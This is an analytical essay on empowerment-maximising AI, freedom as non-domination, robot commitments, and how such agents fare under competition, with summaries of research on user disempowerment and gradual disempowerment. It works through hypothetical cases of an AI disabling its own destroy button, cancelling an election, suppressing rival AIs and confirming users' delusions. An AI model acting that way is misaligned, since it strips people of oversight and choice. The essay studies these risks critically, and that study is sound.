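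Domination can be added to the formal measures, but doing so has a drawback. Suppose a woman must try one of three doors, each leading to a different room, and a robot can lock any of them. If the robot's model predicts that the robot will leave them all open, her empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. The robot's unused power to lock the doors doesn't lower this figure, as with the lamp switch in the first section.

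One could instead calculate her empowerment by assuming that the robot restricts her as much as it can. It would then lock whichever door she tried, and she would stay in the hall whatever she did. Her empowerment would be 0 because only one outcome would be possible.

| Robot | Empowerment, predicted behaviour | Empowerment, worst behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot lock the doors | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
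| Can lock them but never does | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| Locks the door she tries one time in ten | 1.43 bits | 0 |

The usual measure gives the same score in the first two rows, although republicans regard one as freedom and the other as domination. The worst-case measure gives them different scores, but it gives the same score to a robot that never locks a door and one that sometimes does. A robot that maximised the worst-case measure but could not give up its power over the locks would score 0 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to leave the doors open.

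The worst-case measure is also broader than domination as Pettit defines it. A fire officer who can lock a door, but must answer to a court for doing so, lowers the score to 0 just as the robot does. A designer could leave out actions that a court would prevent, but would then have to judge which courts are effective, which the formula doesn't help with.

The designer must also decide whose worst behaviour to consider. If the measure covers other people's worst behaviour as well as the robot's, almost everyone scores close to 0 all the time, because any passer-by might attack them. A robot that maximised this measure would have a strong reason to disarm the passers-by or lock them up. Considering only the robot's worst behaviour is safer, but people's scores would then not rise when they escaped each other's power.

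### The gentle giant

Two other political philosophers, Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, argue that an unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference probable. The middle column of the table roughly follows this view. The woman loses 0.15 bits if the robot interferes one time in ten, and nothing if it is certain never to interfere.

They answer Pettit's argument about flattery by counting combinations of actions. If the doorkeeper opens doors only for people who flatter him, the woman can flatter him and enter a room, but she can't enter a room without flattering him. She has lost that combination, so flattery doesn't make her fully free.

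Empowerment can reflect this loss if the designer counts flattering and not flattering as different outcomes. Without a doorkeeper, she can enter any of three rooms, whether or not she has flattered someone, which makes six outcomes, or 2.58 bits. With a doorkeeper who demands flattery, she can enter any of the three rooms after flattering him or stay in the hall without flattering him, which makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. The doorkeeper reduces her empowerment by 0.58 bits even if she always flatters him and he never shuts a door.

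Kramer and Pettit disagree about whether someone who could close off other people's options, but has no wish to, makes them less free. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule the nearby community but hates the idea and lives alone in a cave. Kramer thinks the community loses hardly any freedom by having him as a neighbour. Pettit would reply that its members live as they please only because of what the giant happens to want.

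On Kramer and Carter's view, an AI that widens everyone's options while keeping the ability to close them leaves people almost entirely free, as long as it is very unlikely to close them. The actual probability must be low, whatever the AI predicts about its own conduct, and it must stay low for as long as the AI exists. A chance of one in a thousand each year comes to about 10 per cent over a century, and people might never recover if the AI closed their options even once. Anyone who takes this view of freedom should therefore want strong evidence about how the AI will behave, and at present nobody knows how to get it for a system much more capable than its examiners.

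In a third view, the philosopher Morgan Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would reduce people's freedom but doubts that this would be bad. His condition, quoted in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, is that the right kind of agent does the reducing. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere "for the right reasons". This nearly describes an AI that maximises human options, but people would have no remedy if they disagreed with the AI about which reasons are right.

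### Rewarding a robot for tying its own hands

A robot that can make binding commitments could use them to limit its own power over people's options. The first version of Heitzig and Potham's theory gives it a reason to do so. The robot models each person as planning for the worst action the robot has not already committed to avoid. They say that this assumption is "not for realism". It is meant to encourage the robot to make commitments, because each one removes some of the bad outcomes that the modelled person fears.

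Suppose the woman wants what is behind one of the three doors, and the robot intends to leave them all open but has made no promise. In the robot's model, she expects it to lock whichever door she tries. All three look equally hopeless to her, so she picks one at random and gets what she wants one time in three. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2, her individual power is $\log_2(3\times\tfrac19)=-1.58$ bits. If the robot commits to leaving the doors open, she goes straight to the right one and her power rises by more than 3 bits, to 1.58 bits.

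But the worst case affects only how she chooses. The robot calculates whether she succeeds from its own actual behaviour, under which the doors are open. If it modelled her as walking to the right door out of habit, her power would be 1.58 bits without any commitment. The score therefore measures how much distrust harms her decisions, not the robot's power over her.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives commitments from a theorem and no longer builds the worst case into the objective. The theorem covers a robot that always takes the best action and one perfectly rational person, who thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out. If the robot can bind itself, it never does worse, and usually does better, by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. The robot behaves the same way with or without the commitment, so the person can do at least as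 well as before, and knowing what the robot will do may let her make a better plan. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to commit, since empowerment does not depend on what people believe.

For example, suppose the woman can reach the garden through a door that the robot controls or by a rough path that gets her there 60 per cent of the time. The robot intends to leave the door open. If she thinks there is an even chance that it will lock the door, she takes the path. A commitment to leave the door open would raise her chance of success from 60 per cent to 100. But if she is already 90 per cent sure that the door will be open, she uses it without a commitment, so making one adds nothing to the robot's score.

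Under the revised theory, therefore, a robot that people trust enough, like a well-liked master, no longer has a reason to bind itself. The first version is less realistic but gives better protection here. Its robot still has a reason to bind itself because it imagines a person who always fears the worst, however much the real person trusts it.

Another problem is that the robot commits to whatever it already thought best, which could include disabling its own destroy button. A master who publishes his rules and sticks to them is easier to live with than one who acts on impulse, but the people under him still have no say in the rules.

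Heitzig and Potham also describe an arrangement that gives people some say. The robot has a few buttons and labels each with a plan, which it must follow if someone presses that button. To choose the plans, it sorts a person's possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons and finds the best plan for each group. The person then decides which plan the robot follows, but can choose only from the plans it offers. Heitzig and Potham note that in general the robot could not explain every detail of a complicated plan, so the person might not know exactly what she was choosing.

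### Who would enforce the promise

In both versions of the theory, the robot cannot break a commitment because the model removes the forbidden actions from the robot's available actions. Heitzig and Potham do not specify who or what would remove them in reality. Courts can enforce contracts between people because they are stronger than either party, but a superintelligence would have no stronger party above it to enforce its commitments.

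One solution is for the robot to give up the means to break its promise, for instance by handing over the only key. This works for a household robot but less well for a machine that could make another key. A promise may also lose its force as the robot gains power, because after ten years the robot may easily undo what it could not undo when it made the promise. Heitzig and Potham expect that the robot's power may grow faster than people's.

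The robot's designers could build the promise into it, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose that kind of fixed limit on a superintelligence. Heitzig and Potham's optional safeguard against corruption gives the robot a reason to accept outside limits while it is still uncorrupted, but someone would still have to maintain those limits afterwards.

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, mentions in a footnote that a group of AI systems could set up institutions that restrict what its members can do to humans, particularly if some of them care about human flourishing. He still considers domination likely, because his paper assumes systems that don't care about human flourishing.

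Constitutional states show that a promise can hold without a stronger party to enforce it. A state is the strongest party in its territory, yet some states keep to their constitutions for centuries because courts, parliaments, armies and voters can each obstruct the others. This works only if no single part can defeat all the rest. A group of AI systems could meet that condition if the systems were independent, but copies of one model would probably share faults and might fail together. Humans would also need to hold some of the blocking power themselves, or their options would still be controlled by AI systems, only by several instead of one.

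### Human masters and the missing vote

Defenders of an empowering AI can point out that people already have masters. Sparrow himself says that many employees and many women know what it is like to live with someone who can interfere with them on a whim. If an AI taught an employee new skills and found her other job offers, her manager would have less power over her, and republicans should count that as a gain in freedom. Whether she should accept the AI's power over her in exchange depends on who her present masters are. Bales distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society from the loss of democratic control.

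However, human domination usually leaves some way out. An employee can resign, join a union or vote for better labour laws, and people have overthrown dictators. If a superintelligence were as powerful as Sparrow supposes, its subjects could do none of these things. An AI that freed people from weaker masters by taking unbeatable power over everyone would improve most people's daily lives, but its domination would be much harder to escape.

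Bales separates domination from two other kinds of disempowerment, which he calls *incapacitation* and *disenfranchisement*. People are incapacitated when they lose the ability to build a good life, for instance by finding food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. He defines domination as illegitimate power over someone, so a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent does not dominate it. An AI that maximises each person's options has strong reasons to prevent incapacitation but much less reason to prevent disenfranchisement, because one person has very little influence over civilisation to begin with.

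Heitzig and Potham's formula can even count against voting. Suppose about a million people vote on whether to adopt plan A or plan B. The formula calculates one voter's power by averaging over everything the others might want, which makes their votes equivalent to coin tosses. Her vote raises her chance of getting the plan she prefers from 50 per cent to about 50.04. If these two plans are the only goals considered and the exponent is 2, her individual power is $\log_2(2\times 0.5004^2)$, or almost exactly −1 bit.

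If the AI cancels the election and announces that it will carry out plan A, she is certain to get her choice if she wants A and certain not to if she wants B. Her power is then $\log_2(1+0)=0$ bits. Cancelling the election raises every voter's measured power by about 1 bit, because the formula gives a higher value when the outcome is more certain and gives almost no weight to a single vote.

A footnote in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests measuring the power of groups as well as individuals, which is a possible remedy. If there is an election, the voters together have 1 bit of power because they can bring about either plan, compared with 0 bits if the AI decides. An AI that gave enough weight to the group's power would hold the election. But it could still cancel the next one, so republicans would not call the voters free.

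## Whether an agent that gives others options survives competition

An AI that widens people's options uses computing time, electricity and money that a rival could put into its own growth. Whether this objective is *stable under competition* depends largely on whether the people who benefit from the AI help keep it running.

### What giving costs the giver

A small model shows the problem. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about real AI systems. A large population contains agents that give and agents that don't. In each round, every agent meets another at random. A giver pays a cost of 1 to provide its partner with a benefit of 3, and a non-giver provides nothing. Each agent also earns 10 from other work. The agents then multiply in proportion to their totals, much as a company might run more copies of whatever earns most. If $x$ is the share of givers, the totals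 are

$$\text{giver}=10+3x-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{non-giver}=10+3x$$

Givers and non-givers are equally likely to meet a giver, so they receive the same help, but only givers lose anything by helping. If half the agents give, givers have 10.5 each and non-givers 11.5, and the share of givers falls to 47.7 per cent in the next round. If the share starts at 90 per cent, it falls to 10 per cent in about 50 rounds. Everyone ends up worse off, because the average total is 12 when all the agents give and 10 when none do.

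Reciprocity changes the result. Suppose each pair meets five times, and givers help at the first meeting but afterwards only if their partner helped the time before. Two givers who meet gain 10 each in total, while a giver who meets a non-giver loses 1 and then stops helping. Givers of this kind grow in number whenever they make up more than an eighth of the population. But an assistant built to widen people's options cannot easily copy them, because its objective rewards it for helping people who give it nothing in return.

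The people who benefit could instead choose which assistants survive. Suppose each person uses one assistant that gives and one that doesn't, and passes half the benefit, 1.5, to whichever she thinks helped her. If she always identifies the giver correctly, it ends up 0.5 ahead. If she is right with probability $q$, the giver's lead is $1.5(2q-1)-1$, so it survives only if she is right more than about 83 per cent of the time.

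No published experiment seems to have made option-widening assistants compete with other kinds for users or resources. The closest work is theoretical. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes up Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines might treat people kindly because they depend on them. In its model, AI systems sometimes fail, and people prefer to restore the ones that behave well. This gives good behaviour a reproductive advantage if the systems still need people to restore them and people can tell which ones behave well.

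Suppose 30 per cent of all AI systems fail each year, and people restore nine in ten of the failed systems that give others options (givers) but only four in ten of the rest. Then 97 per cent of givers keep running, compared with 82 per cent of non-givers. If giving slows a system's growth by a tenth, the givers' figure drops to 87, which is still above 82. But if all the systems can repair two thirds of their own failures, the survival rates rise to 99 and 94 per cent, and the same reduction for slower growth puts givers behind, at 89 to 94. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* also concludes, more generally, that growing autonomy weakens the advantage of treating people well.

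### Groups of agents that pursue empowerment

Researchers have put several empowerment-driven agents together, but none could die out or multiply. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, two simulated pendulums were joined by a tendon, and each could turn only its own hinge. Each pendulum's empowerment measured its influence over its own angle, and this influence tends to be high when the pendulum balances upright. As described earlier, when each maximised its own empowerment, a much stronger pendulum usually held the weaker one down.

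When one pendulum maximised the other's empowerment, the pendulum receiving help reached the top over a much wider range of strengths than when each maximised its own, including some at which it could not otherwise have risen. The stronger the helper was, the weaker the other could be and still reach the top. The experiment shows that this kind of help can work, but not that agents who give it would survive competition, because helping had no effect on whether the helper would exist in the next round.

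In a second simulation, 125 agents moved like a flock of birds, each with a built-in tendency to turn the way its neighbours were heading. When they followed only that tendency, they soon all flew in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell steadily because none of them could easily turn away from the group. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Self-interested agents therefore don't always end up with one dominating the others, although in the flock, unlike the pendulums, no agent was stronger than the rest.

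Agents trained together often rely on their partners' habits and fail when those habits change. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) adds an empowerment term to the task reward to make agents more responsive to each other. One version measures how much one agent's action can influence another agent's next action. The other, joint empowerment, measures how much all the agents together can influence what happens next.

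They tested the idea on three tasks. In one, a speaker sent symbols to guide a listener to a target. In another, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without agreeing beforehand who would go where. In the last, three simulated cars shared a road. The table compares a standard method for training several agents at once against the same kind of training with empowerment added. The speaker task used the first version of the empowerment term, and the other two used joint empowerment.

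| Result | Standard training | With empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Listener reaches target, simple version | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| Listener reaches target, with obstacles and too few symbols | 40.5% | 61.1% |
| All three agents reach different landmarks | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Collisions between those agents | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Collisions between cars at junctions | 12.7% | 5.6% |

The extra term made no real difference to the easy task but helped considerably with the harder ones. However, all the agents in a task shared one reward, so none could gain by leaving the work to the others. In the model, givers lose to agents that do this. Van der Heiden and her colleagues left competition, and partners the agents had never met, to later research.

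### What people reward when they rate an assistant

If people choose which assistants survive, it matters whether they prefer help that leaves them in control, and some evidence suggests they do. In a user study in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020), participants judged robots using other methods less social than one that tried to preserve nearby people's empowerment. Most of the programmers in the study described earlier also preferred the coding assistant that stopped where they had a decision to make.

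*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, suggests the opposite. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers used software that let them study the conversations without reading them. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

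They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A single conversation seldom reveals what someone values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. An assistant that confirms a user's delusion has severe potential to distort her beliefs. If she asks it to decide who is right in a quarrel, it could distort her value judgements, and if she sends her partner a message that it wrote, her action may not fit her values.

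This differs from empowerment measured in bits. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation isn't disempowered by this definition, since she can still get where she wants to go. She is disempowered if she sends a message that an assistant wrote for her and later recognises it as false to herself. An assistant that maximised her options would have no reason to avoid writing the message, because it gives her one more thing she could send.

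Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. If 0.076 per cent of conversations on a service with 100 million a day had severe potential to distort beliefs, that would be about 76,000 cases a day.

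Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Others sent messages Claude had written and came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the assistant. The ratings are also rough. Over 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test with only four levels.

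Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, approval was well below average, often because they expressed regret. Where they had adopted false beliefs, approval was still above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

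In the model, assistants that give others options survive only if people usually recognise who helped them. This is a problem for selection by users, because a misled user may reward an assistant for misleading her, which is worse than if she chose at random. A small difference in approval could be enough for assistants that don't give options to take over. Suppose 84 per cent of users approve of a version that decides for them and 80 per cent approve of one that doesn't, and each round a company scales the number of copies of each version in proportion to its approval. The first version would grow from a tenth of all copies to half in 45 rounds. If the company kept only the more popular version, that version would replace the other at once.

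The ratings don't prove that people prefer to give up control. Only some users leave a rating, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Many had also asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I say". Together with the coding study, the results suggest that people value control most when they already know what they want, as the programmers did. People who are less sure, such as someone in the middle of a break-up, may be glad to have somebody else decide.

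Companies do not have to train on raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over. This did not much change the rate of disempowering answers. Training with such a model would not push an assistant strongly towards taking over, but it would not correct one that already did so.

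Competition could also favour agents that make people depend on them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can either answer a person's question or cultivate her reliance on its advice. An adviser that cultivates reliance resembles a company that first wins customers who will find it hard to leave and then profits from them. An assistant that taught people to manage without it would give up that advantage.

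### Scoring assistants on human agency

Users' approval could help decide which assistants survive, but so could tests by buyers and regulators of how well assistants support human control. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is such a test and covers six kinds of behaviour. One language model wrote 500 requests for each kind, and another marked the answers of 25 assistants by deducting points from ten. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

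| Behaviour | Average | Differences between assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about missing information | 24.2% | Four of the newest scored 62 to 81%; twelve older ones scored under 10% |
| Accepts the user's unusual values | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%; Anthropic 25.1% |
| Corrects a false statement unprompted | 39.6% | xAI highest, at 50.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%; xAI 17.8% |
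| Helps the user learn instead of giving the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%; GPT-5 42.9% |
| Declines to act as a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 models up to 94%; Claude 4 models 12 to 24% |

Anthropic's assistants scored highest overall but lowest on accepting unusual values. In the tests of unusual values, a user might say that she cares deeply about palindromes, then ask for help with a decision where acting on that value would cost her money. Claude tended to steer her towards the option that was better financially.

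The last row of the table suggests that support for human control doesn't automatically grow as assistants improve. Anthropic's earlier models almost always declined to become a user's partner or personal adviser, while its later ones usually agreed. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that companies may have incentives to stop building models that refuse. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the approval ratings in the Claude study.

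The scores depend on contestable judgements. To test whether assistants leave decisions to people, the model wrote requests from users who wanted the assistant to make an important choice for them and explained why it should, for example because they were under stress. Most assistants expressed hesitation but then recommended something. They lose points for this, although a person can ignore a recommendation and so still has as many options as before. The 468 people who marked a sample of the answers often disagreed with each other. The language model's marks matched their average more closely than individual raters' marks did, but the match was only moderate.

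The newest assistants tested, such as GPT-5, date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about what companies sell now. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training assistants to maximise the score. An assistant trained that way could learn to ask a clarifying question before every answer, even when the user had already explained what she wanted.

### Losing influence without an enemy

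Even if users always chose the assistant that gave them the most control, people could still lose influence as a group. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI seeking power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. For example, a government that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

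If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, and a company whose staff are AI systems doesn't face strikes. When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to keep it in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

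Competition drives the process. Suppose two shipping companies use equally capable AIs. One AI brings every major decision to a human manager, while the other decides alone. If waiting for the manager raises costs by 4 per cent and customers choose by price, the first company loses business. Its AI does everything an empowering assistant should, but the manager still loses her options when the company closes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

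An AI that counted each person's options could miss a loss of human influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the American economy. If the economy grew tenfold while people's spending only doubled, their share would fall to 14 per cent. Everyone might be able to buy more than before, so the AI would record a gain, even though most of the economy no longer responded to what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

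Critics doubt that people would let that happen. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one sceptic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building for machines. This objection is good against the absolute version, at least while elections still decide who governs, but weaker against the relative version, in which most people are comfortable and have no obvious reason to protest.

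Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out organised resistance. People also react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Major conflict over AI might therefore begin before the technology can displace most workers. Jedlička's argument is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the people who resist would win or would agree on what to protect.

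Another reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might govern better. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they appeared, and guesses that this kind of catastrophe is about ten times less likely than one caused by misaligned AI or by a few people seizing power. The disagreement is partly about whether good government is enough to justify the transfer. Someone who cares mainly about results could accept it if the AI governed well, while a republican would object even then, unless people could take the decisions back.

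Personal AI assistants might help people organise to defend themselves. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that even perfectly loyal assistants would solve the problem. He asked readers to imagine several communities in an arms race, each with a highly intelligent AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might race to make threats they could not take back. He said his view depended on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent, and he was not certain which.

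### One assistant among many, or one without rivals

A single empowering AI among many others could help its users a lot. It might survive wherever people can see what it does for them, as they can with a programming tool, or wherever the law requires assistants to leave certain decisions to people. But it could not keep an economy dependent on human work, and if it limited its help in order to protect bystanders, its users might replace it with one that didn't.

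The terms people get from AI systems also depend on what people can offer or withhold. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this bargaining position. In the version of the model used for calculations, an AI can be less than fully aligned and people will still do well, provided human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. An assistant that taught people skills would help them keep up, but AI capability would probably grow faster than people could learn.

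An AI strong enough to suppress its rivals would escape this competition, and its objective might give it a reason to suppress them. Suppose a woman can attain 16 goals with the AI's help and 3 more because she can switch to any of three rivals. If the AI predicts that competition will eventually leave her with 8 goals, and it values the future enough, it will shut the rivals down to keep her at 16. The robot that disabled its destroy button made the same calculation, and the AI could make the same mistake by overestimating its own usefulness or the danger from its rivals.

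Once an AI had suppressed its rivals, users could no longer limit its power by switching to another assistant. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even with no competitors, a single AI required to protect human welfare could find it worthwhile to remove people's influence. Laws might still protect people, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that once people have lost their leverage, only another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself could enforce them. If the AI had suppressed its rivals, no other AI could do this, and people would have to rely on the constraints built into it.
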